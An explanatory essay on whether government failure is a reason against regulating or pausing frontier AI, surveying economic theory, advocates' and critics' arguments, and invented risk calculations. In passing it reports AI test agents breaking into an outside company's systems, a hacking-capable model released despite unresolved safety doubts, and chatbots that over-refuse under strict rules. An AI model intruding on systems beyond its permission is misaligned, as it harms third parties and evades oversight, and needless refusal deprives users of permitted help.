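# Government failure as an argument against regulating or pausing frontier AI

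## What do government failure and AI regulation mean?

Economists use the term "government failure" when a government's action, or its refusal to act, leaves people worse off than an attainable alternative would. It is the counterpart of market failure. Critics of regulation have relied on the idea since the 1960s in disputes over issues such as fisheries, rent control and public monopolies. Some economists, free-market writers and AI researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence and conclude that governments should neither regulate nor pause frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training them.

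The critics draw that conclusion because they expect governments' weaknesses to do more damage than AI companies would if left alone. Governments lack information, answer to interest groups and rarely repeal their mistakes. Whether the critics are right depends mostly on facts about AI and governments, but a careless definition of "failure" can settle the dispute before anyone looks at those facts.

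### Two kinds of failure

A market failure occurs when private choices leave people worse off than an attainable alternative would. The usual cause is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Three more months of testing would cost the company $10 million and prevent an expected $50 million of damage by criminals who use the model to break into hospitals' computers. The hospitals are not its customers and would struggle to trace an attack to the model, so the company expects to pay for only $2 million of the damage. With these invented numbers, skipping the tests would save the company a net $8 million but leave society as a whole $40 million worse off.

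Charles Wolf, an economist at the RAND Corporation (an American policy research institute), gives the general condition in a paper that this section returns to below, Wolf (1978), in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*. Output of a good is efficient when

mc = v + Σe

where mc is the cost of producing one more unit, v is what the buyer pays for it, and Σe adds up what that unit is worth to everybody else. For a harmful side effect Σe is negative. A producer who looks only at mc and v will therefore make too much of a harmful thing and too little of a beneficial one. Wolf counts three further sources of market failure: falling costs that favour a single dominant producer, poor information or immobile resources, and unfair distribution (which, as he admits, most economists leave out).

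The same standard applies to government failure. A licensing rule that keeps a useful medical model off the market for two years and prevents no harm would be a failure by action. A legislature that could have required the three months of testing at little cost but did not would have failed by inaction. The hospital example then counts as both a market failure and a government failure, so anyone adding up the two kinds of failure should count the loss only once.

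Some people would not accept the second example. The legal scholar Barak Orbach reports in *What Is Government Failure?* that the phrase grew out of the attack on regulation in the 1960s, and that many people believe inaction cannot be a government failure. By that definition, a government that passes no AI law has not failed, whatever happens afterwards. In *Defining Government Failure*, Orbach (2013) rejects this restriction, and he also rejects perfection as the test of success, calling it impractical. The case against regulation would succeed by definition if inaction never counted as failure, or if every imperfection did, since no agency has ever been perfect.

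*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines regulatory failure as an intervention missing its stated objectives or producing net social harm. The second criterion is close to the definition above, but the first is a different test. A law whose stated goal is to end AI-assisted fraud fails that first test if it only halves the fraud, even though people may be much better off with the law than without it.

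### From Sidgwick to public choice

The central idea is older than the term. Wolf quotes it from the Victorian philosopher and economist Henry Sidgwick, in a work he cites from 1901. Sidgwick argued that the shortcomings of private enterprise don't by themselves justify government intervention, because the drawbacks of intervention may be worse. He wrote that they may be worse "in any particular case", so someone has to examine each case. Later users of the argument often drop this qualification.

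Ronald Coase, the British economist who later won the Nobel prize, turned the remark into a method. His article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1961) begins with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Coase argues that if the two could bargain at no cost, they would use the land the same way whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage. Economists later called this result the Coase theorem and often took it as a reason to leave markets alone. *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost* (Frischmann and Marciano, 2015) shows that this reading nearly reverses Coase's argument. The cost-free bargain takes up the early sections, the first four of which fill seven and a half of the article's forty-four pages. Coase then drops the assumption as unrealistic and asks economists to compare the total product of the arrangements actually available. He criticises both laissez-faire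 and the idealised models, but early surveys of the literature left out most of this.

In 1964 Coase complained that economists had a category called "market failure" but none called "government failure". He thought they would make little progress until they saw that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures". This idea is the root of comparative institutional analysis, the practice of choosing between imperfect institutions by comparing how each would perform in practice. The Daily Economy's *Government Failure in One Lesson* similarly asks which imperfect system handles a specific problem better in a particular context.

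In 1969 the American economist Harold Demsetz named the opposite habit the "nirvana approach". Now usually called the nirvana fallacy, it means rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an ideal one, without comparing it with the real alternatives. Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention compared with an ideal, and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for research. In a passage reprinted in Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), Demsetz says the approach is prone to three mistaken assumptions: that the grass is greener on the other side, that lunch is free, and that people could be different from what they are.

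Zhang, in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), finds all three in proposals for AI policy:

- **Greener grass.** Supporters of licensing and audits describe the profit motive of AI companies at length and then assume that officials would do better. Zhang wants them to show it, given that governments lack technical expertise and react slowly.
- **Free lunch.** Article 4 of China's 2023 rules for generative AI lists so many forbidden outputs that, on Zhang's reading, it demands zero risk. The cost is a chatbot that keeps apologising and refusing.
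- **Different people.** Some scholars would place a legal duty of truthfulness on language models, though the models learn careless speech from people who speak carelessly. Rules that require AI decisions to be explainable can likewise ask for more than any human decision-maker could supply.

The demand for a comparison is sound, and Zhang says the essay criticizes a way of thinking, not the conclusions of particular proposals. Its weakest step is the claim that AI companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily. Zhang adds elsewhere that self-regulation works best where ordinary users can see the improvement, but the patients in the hospital example are not users and cannot see it. For harms like these, a company disciplined by its customers is itself an ideal, and comparing a real regulator with it repeats the error Demsetz described, with the market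 idealized instead of the government.

Public choice, the branch of economics that James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), offers a reason to expect government failure. It treats voters, politicians and officials as people who follow their own incentives, just as economists treat shoppers and firms. A voter has little reason to study AI policy, since one vote almost never decides an election. A politician gains more from a visible new law than from ten years of dull enforcement, and an official may care about budget, rank or avoiding trouble. The school's best-known prediction is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator is steered towards the interests of the industry it governs. These predictions assume only that people do not become more selfless when they take a government job.

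### Wolf's four kinds of non-market failure

By the 1970s economists had a clear list of the ways markets fail but no comparable list for governments. Wolf tried to draw one up in a 1979 journal article. He speaks of "non-market" failure because the theory also covers universities, churches and other bodies funded by taxes or donations rather than sales. His approach overlaps with public choice, although he later criticized that school for neglecting inertia, tradition and routine.

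The list starts with the unusual nature of what such bodies produce. Nobody can easily define or measure a unit of national defence or environmental protection, so agencies measure what they spend instead. They get little feedback on quality, because citizens cannot switch to another provider. Usually only one agency does a given job, and no reliable mechanism shuts down an activity that does not work. On the demand side, politicians earn credit for publicising a problem and passing a law, and much less for making the law work, which encourages programmes that start before anyone knows how to run them. An AI safety agency would have a severe measurement problem, because its main product would be disasters that do not happen.

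**Officials' private goals.** An agency that lacks a measure of real success invents internal ones, which Wolf calls "internalities", and its staff then work towards those. In his plainest example, a businessman whom the United States Postal Service asked to take over its management in 1972 found that postmasters' pay depended on how many employees, branch offices or trucks they had. A postmaster who found a way to deliver the same letters with fewer people therefore risked a pay cut. In Wolf's notation the efficiency condition becomes mc + Σi = Σv, where mc is marginal cost, Σi is the added cost of serving the internal goals, which the public pays without benefit, and Σv is the value of the unit to everyone who benefits from it.

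**Costs without a market test.** A firm that wastes money eventually loses business to one that doesn't. Agencies face less of that pressure, so Wolf expects their costs to be higher than necessary and to rise over time. He quotes a departing director of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, who said that 80 percent of its budget went on a huge central bureaucracy in Rome, 11 percent on publications that nobody read, and 9 percent on meetings and largely unnecessary travel. Wolf grants that the details may be extreme. The idea also needs some adjustment for regulators, because a regulator's own budget may be small while the companies it regulates bear most of the cost.

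**Unintended side effects.** Governments work through large organisations and imprecise policies, which can affect things far removed from what they were meant to change. Wolf calls these effects "derived externalities". For instance, regulators of electricity and gas companies often try to hold prices near cost by capping profit at a percentage of the capital a company has invested. Because the permitted profit rises with capital, the company has a reason to buy more equipment than it needs. Wolf thinks the resulting waste may be as large as the problem the regulation was meant to cure. A rule backfires when a side effect like this raises the risk that the rule was meant to lower.

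**Unequal power.** Public programmes distribute authority unequally, much as markets do with income. Officials who decide who gets a licence, a contract or a welfare payment can favour their friends. Wolf mentions import licences that officials grant to their relatives and associates. An official who decides which companies may train a frontier model could do the same, with more money at stake.

Much of Wolf's evidence is anecdotal, and it comes largely from bodies that deliver mail, buy aircraft or run railways, and only partly from regulators. He acknowledges that private firms show the same vices to a lesser extent, and that the theory predicts the direction of a failure much better than its size. The most important question is whether the market or the non-market failure is larger, and he writes that the answer is "in general, indeterminate". Wolf meant his list as a checklist for policy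 analysts to use in looking for problems in a particular proposal before a programme starts, not as a presumption against all proposals.

### The range of AI measures

AI regulation covers proposals that have little in common beyond their subject. Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict an activity from policies that enable one through incentives or favourable conditions. The dispute over government failure is mainly about restrictive policies, and the table lists the main ones from least to most restrictive.

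| Measure | What it requires | What government must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents | Receive reports and notice false or missing ones |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm that their models cause | Run courts that can trace harm to a model and set damages |
| Audits | Outside experts check a developer's safety claims | Decide who may audit and what a good audit contains |
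| Licensing | Developers obtain permission before they train or release a model | Judge in advance which models are safe enough |
| National pause | Developers in one country stop training more capable models | Detect and stop large training runs at home |
| International pause | Developers in all participating countries stop | Agree on terms with rival states and verify that they comply |

The rows are only roughly in order, since unlimited liability could burden a company more than a licence that officials hand out freely. A "pause" can mean a binding halt to the training of more capable models, or a cap on it, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Still, the requirements in the right-hand column grow more demanding towards the bottom, and regulatory errors do more harm. A regulator can over-regulate by blocking what was safe enough, or under-regulate by allowing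 what was not. An unnecessary disclosure rule wastes some paperwork and staff time, while an unnecessary pause withholds useful models from everybody. An argument from government failure that is convincing against licensing may therefore have little force against disclosure, so anyone who says that government failure is a reason against "AI regulation" should say which row they mean.

As of early October 2026, the measures in the upper rows of the table exist in law and those in the lowest two do not. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Union has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report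 critical incidents. Ordinary liability law already applies to AI companies, and a revised European directive that expressly treats software as a product applies from December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. California and Illinois have passed audit laws. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train a frontier model. China comes closer to licensing because its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. No country has enacted a pause on training, and no treaty provides for one. Both remain proposals. The best known is still the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which called on developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months,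 and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused.

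## How does the argument from government failure run?

Nobody has to think AI harmless, or trust AI companies, to argue against regulating it. The most careful critics accept that companies take too many risks and argue that governments would still make matters worse. Against a licence for large training runs, for instance, their case goes like this:

1. Frontier AI could bring great benefits and great harm, and companies left alone will take more risk than is good for everybody else.
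2. A rule improves on this only if officials know enough to write and enforce it well, and have reasons to do so.
3. Officials know less about the technology than the companies do. They gain little from preventing a distant or worldwide harm, and much from pleasing organised groups and keeping up with rival states.
4. The rule that a government adopts will therefore be worse than the one that safety advocates had in mind.
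5. Governments rarely repeal their mistakes, so the damage will last.
6. All told, the rule will leave people worse off than they would be if only customers, courts and existing law restrained the companies.

Therefore the government should not adopt the rule.

A reader could accept the first five premises and still reject the conclusion. Suppose a badly designed licence prevents $5 billion of damage and causes $3 billion. It is a government failure if a better licence was attainable, but it is still worth having if the alternative is no licence. Only the sixth premise compares the rule with having no rule. Public choice supports the third premise but does not establish the sixth, and Wolf thought theory could not settle in general whether market failure or government failure is larger. Critics therefore need a reason that applies to the particular rule, and they have offered four.

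### Four versions

The simplest version of the argument is that a rule will not reduce the risk, because dangerous work will continue somewhere the rule does not apply. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, saying that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Americans can slow AI at home but not in China.

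Other critics expect the benefits lost to the rule to outweigh the harm it prevents. In a paper on state and local AI laws, the Cato Institute counts the expense of running a rule, the output lost straight away, and the longer-term loss of products and companies that never appear. Lawmakers may ignore the longer-term loss partly because it is hard to see. It is also hard to measure. The paper cites bank forecasts that AI could add 2 to 10 percent to world output within a few years, but a given rule would forfeit only some of that. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies too. The comparison fits a permanent ban on AI better than a halt to training larger models, since people could keep using existing models during a halt.

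A rule could also backfire. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that people should take loss of control over frontier AI seriously, but expects that during a pause defenders would lose their technological lead as attackers caught up. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, argue that people learn to make a technology safe, and to design institutions for it, only by building and deploying it, so a pause would stop that learning. They add that earlier predictions of catastrophe did not come true. That is some evidence against the forecasters, but weaker models could not have caused many of the harms people fear from stronger ones.

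The last version of the argument accepts that a rule may work but objects to the lasting powers it gives the government. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected speech. Cochrane fears that officials who approve models in advance will begin by asking a chatbot who won the 2020 election. Huddleston and DeHaven, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, worry more about Washington gaining the power to pick a winner than about it picking the wrong one. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises a related concern, that public pressure could make a pause permanent.

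Some of the evidence for this last version concerns public ownership rather than safety rules. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed public stakes in AI companies, which the Cato Institute (2026) criticised as a route to "state control". Sanders's plan would make the companies hand over half their stock. Ownership on that scale would give officials far more influence than a duty to report incidents would, so an objection to it does not apply to every rule.

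### Tabarrok on the incentives of governments

In April 2024, Maxwell Tabarrok combined several of these versions in a short post on his blog *Maximum Progress*. The post, *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok 2024), distinguishes misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system acts on its own against human interests. Tabarrok expected governments to handle misuse as they handle other technologies, with some reasonable rules and many costly ones. He thought no government would even consider regulating misalignment. The European Union's AI Act contradicts that prediction, since it now counts problems of human control among the serious risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

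His deeper claim is about incentives, and it has three parts. He begins with short-sighted officials. Most victims of a worldwide catastrophe would live outside any one country's borders, and the danger may lie beyond the next election, so a politician gains little by preventing it. Tabarrok points to public debt and climate change. Governments leave large debts to future taxpayers, and they spend billions subsidising fossil fuels while avoiding remedies such as a carbon tax. (Several countries do tax carbon, so the tendency is not a law of nature.)

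A LessWrong commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone would then entrust the problem to firms, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that even a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil in the last season, because doing so would lower the sale price of the farm. Owners therefore care about the future in a way that a politician at the end of a term does not. This is a good answer about harm to the farm itself, but it doesn't cover poison that runs off into a neighbour's well, because the buyer of the farm won't pay less for that unless the neighbour can sue. Similarly, the share price of an AI company reflects only the losses that the company expects to bear, and shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage its models do.

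The argument also rests on rivalry between states. Governments want AI for their armies, for policing and for propaganda, and rules on private developers won't stop them. Tabarrok mentions drones in Ukraine and Israel, and American military contracts with the technology companies Palantir and Anduril. He expects government control to slow AI overall but to favour its most dangerous uses over its civilian ones. He cites the precedent of nuclear technology, where governments raced to build weapons while cracking down on civilian power.

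Finally, officials favour small, organised groups at everybody else's expense. At a Senate hearing on AI, Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news media and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal, also at the hearing, quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the threat superhuman AI poses to human existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Tabarrok concludes that even if safety campaigners can frighten lawmakers, they have no control over what the lawmakers do next.

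Tabarrok thinks even a successful campaign can backfire later. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of a project before they approve it. Tabarrok says it now obstructs clean energy, partly because oil and gas have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack. He expects AI permits to backfire in the same way. They might, but the environmental law took decades to produce the result he describes. If the worst dangers of AI are only a few years off, a permit system that decays over decades could still provide most of its benefit in time.

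Tabarrok admits that private incentives are "far from perfect", but says that a case for government involvement needs a reason to believe that governments can *reliably* improve them. This holds governments to a stricter standard than companies, since Tabarrok would leave development with companies that sometimes fail. A rule that sometimes fails may still be worth adopting if it helps on average.

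### Kokotajlo's reply and Ngo's answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied under Tabarrok's post that supporters of regulation already know that rules often misfire or fall to regulatory capture. He wrote that they want to try anyway because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo in effect accepts most of the premises but rejects the sixth.

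Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that supporters had thought the matter through. He had seen little writing on how capture might make a catastrophe more likely. He also distrusted any argument that a bad measure is worth trying because things are desperate, and quoted the mathematician Scott Garrabrant: "If you think everything is doomed, you should try not to mess anything up". Garrabrant reasons that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses whatever it does, so people's choices matter most if the pessimists are wrong. In that case, drastic action could ruin a future that would otherwise have gone well.

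Garrabrant's reasoning depends on the assumption that drastic action achieves little when the danger is real. A pessimist who thinks a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 40 percent has good reason to want the pause.

People who put the chance of catastrophe above 80 percent want very strong rules. Ngo saw a significant chance, though he was not sure how large, that such rules would themselves cause a catastrophe. They might lead to totalitarian government, or they might leave governments in charge of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) when companies would have done it better. The second danger arises only if a rule hands development to the state or drives companies out of it, and a duty to publish test results does neither. Another commenter added that leaving companies unregulated does not keep governments out of AI, and that anyone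 who fears bad government alignment work should want a law against it.

Kokotajlo answered that he had called regulation unreliable, not terrible. He compared it to surgery, which often goes badly but which doctors still perform on patients who would probably die without it. He wanted particular rules, not more regulation in general, and asked which serious proposals carried the dangers Ngo had described. Ngo did not name one in the thread. At a minimum, Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. The most he proposed was a single AGI project under the United Nations, in which member countries would vote on each major training run. Ngo's fears are a much stronger objection to the UN project than to the disclosure rules.

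Barnett agreed with Ngo and added that a pause would delay AI's life-saving benefits. About 0.7 percent of people died each year before the pandemic, so he proposed that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least that much to be worthwhile. Kokotajlo accepted this threshold for people concerned mainly with those alive today, and thought that a pause just before AGI would easily exceed it. The threshold favors critics of a pause, because it counts every death during the year as one that AI would have prevented.

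### Doing nothing and doing little

The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market nonprofit, published Basharzad's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* in August 2026. Tabarrok grants that AI companies may endanger outsiders, but Basharzad asks where the market failure is. People predict mass unemployment, he writes, but employment and productivity statistics show little sign of it. One survey found that four in ten employers thought entry-level roles could disappear within five years, but that is a forecast. More than a million people aged 16 to 24 in Britain are not in work, education or training, which he blames on payroll taxes, sickness benefits and the minimum wage more than on AI. He wants governments to wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm, arguing that early rules risk stifling innovation and protecting established firms.

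Waiting is a sensible policy for job losses that build up gradually and appear in monthly figures, but a poor one for sudden or irreversible harms, which Basharzad hardly discusses. His question about market failure already had an answer when he wrote. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the decision to run the test. OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack. This one incident shows that the externality is real, though it does not prove that a new law is the right remedy.

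Cochrane sets a similar burden of proof on the Cato Institute podcast. He says anyone who wants a rule should document a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how regulators might fail. The host, Ryan Bourne, raised a Stanford finding that employment seemed to have fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Cochrane replied that such evidence was thin and the labour market healthy, with unemployment at 4.1 percent. He would deal with problems as they appear. Nobody told Orville Wright how to set the flaps on his aeroplane, he said, and people made flying safer by learning from accidents. Aviation supports only his case for waiting at first, because governments now certify airliners before they carry passengers.

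Overall, Cato's position is less absolute than FEE's. Londono writes that under a light touch the US administration can still act, but should avoid rigid rules before people understand the technology's benefits. Londono's later *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) favours light regulation that addresses "core concerns". Cato's paper on state laws recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products with some protection from liability while officials look for gaps in the law. These writers object most to advance approval, pauses and public ownership, and their objections might not rule out a modest reporting duty.

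### The economists who signed "We Must Act Now"

Basharzad and Cochrane were both responding to a three-paragraph statement that four researchers, including the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, released in July 2026. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people and benefits society. They do not mention a pause, a licence or a new agency.

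More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories included Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, free-market economists at George Mason University. (Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, is a different person.) In *This is something*, Henderson, another free-market economist, agreed with the first two points but thought that "steer" sounded like government control, and was disappointed that Cowen and Tabarrok had signed. The economist Noah Smith, whom a friend had asked to sign, headed his Noahpinion newsletter post about the warning with the "Politician's Fallacy", which reasons from "we must do something" and "this is something" to "we must do this".

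Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, defended the urgency in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This answers Basharzad directly, but it depends on a speed of change that Basharzad disputes.

The two signatures are weak evidence about any particular rule. A person could sign the text and still oppose every restrictive measure, because research and better incentives would satisfy it. But the signatures do suggest that economists who know the case against government well can still think government should prepare.

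### Which versions conflict?

Critics cannot simply add the four versions together, because one can weaken another. If every developer evades the licence for large training runs, it prevents no harm, but it also withholds no useful models. If they all comply and officials refuse every application, the public loses a great deal, but the dangerous training stops too. A critic who claims both that the licence will fail to stop dangerous training and that it will block useful models has to explain which developers would obey it.

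A licence can fail to stop the danger, deprive the public of a great deal of useful work and raise the risk, all without contradiction, because it may bind careful developers and miss reckless ones. If five companies can train frontier models, and four obey while the most reckless moves abroad, the public loses the work of the four careful companies, and the reckless one continues its dangerous work and takes the lead. Tabarrok's argument has this form, with civilian developers inside the rule and armies outside it, and so does the warning about China.

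Whether it happens depends on how far the reckless developer can get without the careful ones. Sacks's post complicates the critics' argument, because he calls OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly at the frontier, with a lead that the companies themselves describe as widening. If he is right, a rule that bound only those two would cover the most capable models for now, and a company outside the rule would start from behind.

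A government can also enforce rules poorly and still abuse its power, up to a point. An official who cannot judge whether a model is safe can still threaten the licence of a company whose chatbot offends the president. But a government that cannot find large training runs can neither fully enforce a pause nor use it to control everyone. Better monitoring would make the pause more effective and the government more dangerous, so the critic would have to choose between objecting to weak enforcement and objecting to abuse of power.

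A critic can consistently think that a licence is as likely to do nothing as to block too much, but should then give each failure only half the weight it would have if it were certain. Choosing a rule involves a similar trade-off. Kokotajlo liked the simplicity of a pause because companies would find a simple rule harder to capture than a detailed system of tests and safeguards, but a mistaken pause would also withhold far more from the public.

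## When is imperfect government still better than none?

The argument that governments should stay out of AI because they regulate badly is not valid as it stands, because it leaves out what would happen without regulation. The argument that governments should take over AI because companies are careless has the same form, and it leaves out what would happen under government control. Hardly anyone accepts both arguments.

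### Ideal regulators and ideal markets

Supporters of AI regulation can commit the nirvana fallacy when they rely on mathematical models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to AGI. If the technology causes a catastrophe, both lose the same amount, but each counts only its own loss. The paper compares them with a "social planner" who chooses for both, counts both losses and has no rival to beat. The planner deploys later than the developers. In the model, developers have the strongest reason to race when they most fear catastrophe and most distrust their rival's precautions.

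This is a good reason to doubt that competition will produce enough caution, but not yet a reason to hand the decision to a government. The model measures how far two companies fall short of an ideal planner, who is benevolent by assumption and has no elections, lobbyists or foreign rivals to worry about. A real agency would fall short of that ideal too.

Critics of regulation make the matching mistake if they assume that companies will slow down whenever the danger is serious. Companies do sometimes slow down. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and publishes on AI risk, reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But it also reports that the researchers who ran the safety tests then told OpenAI they could not tell whether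 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A company that holds back a model gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its own safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A fair comparison is between companies that behave like this and the legislature and agency that would actually write and enforce the rule.

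Some opponents would reject regulation even if the comparison favored it. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author would rather "roll the dice" than accept a national or global regime for regulating intelligence: "Surviving isn’t everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." This objection would apply equally to a regulator that never made a mistake, so it isn't an argument from government failure. Anyone who counts lost liberty among the harms of a rule should be ready to say how much extra risk of death they would accept to keep that liberty, because other people would be running the risk too.

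### The comparison as a formula

A rule is worth having if

(p × a) − (q × b) > c

where p is the chance that the rule works, a is the risk it then removes, q is the chance that it backfires, b is the risk it then adds, and c is its cost. The rule may also do nothing, with a chance of 1 − p − q, and then it neither removes nor adds risk. The amounts a, b and c must all be in the same unit. The unit here is one percentage point of risk that everybody dies. Smaller losses of life fit on the same scale, since a one-point risk to everybody means an expected loss of 1 percent of the people now alive.

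Take an invented case in which frontier AI carries a 5 percent risk of killing everybody. A proposed rule has a 0.3 chance of working, which would bring the risk down to 3 percent. It has a 0.5 chance of doing nothing and a 0.2 chance of backfiring, which would bring the risk up to 6 percent. The expected gain is

(0.3 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) = 0.4 points.

Whether a gain of 0.4 points is enough to justify a rule depends on the harm the rule does. If that harm is delay, measured at Barnett's 0.7 points a year (the yearly death rate), a rule that delayed AI by a year would lose more than it gained. A month's delay would lose about 0.06 points, and the gain would be nearly seven times as large.

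Now suppose the starting risk is 20 percent and the chances of success and backfire are the same. The rule cuts the risk to 12 percent if it works and raises it to 24 percent if it backfires, so the expected gain is (0.3 × 8) − (0.2 × 4) = 1.6 percentage points, more than twice the loss from a year's delay. The table's last column uses Barnett's figure for that loss. The table also includes a case between these two, and all the risks and chances are invented.

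| Risk without the rule | Risk if the rule works (chance 0.3) | Risk if it backfires (chance 0.2) | Expected gain | Longest delay worth accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3% | 6% | 0.4 points | 7 months |
| 10% | 6% | 12% | 0.8 points | 14 months |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | 1.6 points | 27 months |

In every row, the rule fails seven times out of ten but still reduces the risk on average. The average reduction is always 8 percent of the starting risk. Two people who agree about how often governments fail can therefore still disagree about a year's delay if one puts the starting risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent.

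The failure rate is also a poor guide because some failures are much worse than others. Suppose the starting risk is 5 percent. A rule that cuts it to 3 percent one time in ten, and otherwise does nothing, lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average despite failing 90 percent of the time. A rule that makes the same cut half the time, but raises the risk to 8 percent whenever it fails, increases the risk by half a point on average. A long list of failed government programmes is therefore weak evidence against a new rule until someone separates the useless programmes from the harmful ones. Wolf's categories help with this, because waste inside an agency adds to c, while unintended side effects can add to q and b. Ngo's fear that governments would do alignment work worse than companies is mainly a claim about b, and a big enough b can make a rule harmful on average even if it usually works.

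The example also counts a full year's delay against the rule even when the rule does nothing. That is right if developers obey the rule and it turns out to be pointless, but wrong if they ignore it, because then nothing is delayed. If developers evade the rule in every case where it does nothing, a one-year pause delays AI by only six months on average, and the loss from delay is 0.35 points. The rule with a gain of 0.4 then passes after all.

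Nobody knows the starting risk. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe warn that mathematics can make such predictions look precise and empirical. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) They sensibly prefer to examine the specific ways a disaster could happen, which is also how to find better numbers for the formula. Meanwhile, we can calculate how high the starting risk must be to justify a delay. With the invented chances above, a year's delay is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 9 percent, and a month's delay if it exceeds about 0.7 percent. Anyone who accepts those chances and that price but opposes even a month's delay is acting as though the risk were below about 0.7 percent, even if they decline to name a figure.

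### What Barnett's threshold assumes

Barnett put the chance of catastrophe at not much above 10 percent. He found it plausible that a one-year pause could cut that by 0.7 percentage points, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would do so. In the formula's terms, he was doubtful about p and was also making several assumptions about c.

The largest assumption is that AI would end death, or nearly so. If it would prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay loses 0.35 points, and the rule that gained 0.4 points is worth a one-year delay even if every developer obeys. A gap between AGI and the cures would not by itself reduce the loss, because even if the cures come five years after AGI, a year's pause still delays them by a year.

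A one-year pause in frontier training might delay cures by less than a year if medicine keeps improving in the meantime. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones, which could still transform science and medicine.

Barnett's threshold also leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all their lives, whereas a year's delay would prevent few or none, so anyone who cares about future generations should accept a much lower threshold. Barnett knows this but objects, writing that he had no strong urge to "sacrifice everyone I know and love" for a slightly better chance that the species survives.

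Barnett's figure also omits harms that would raise it. A year without AGI might mean lost income, nonfatal illness, and disasters that more capable AI might have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the same trade-off in years of life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on catastrophic risk, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), if it goes well, would hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, then launching gives people longer lives on average whenever

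(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. Most people would refuse that gamble, and Bostrom's later models allow for some of their reasons, such as valuing the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future.

His more useful question is how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. In his basic model, expected life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

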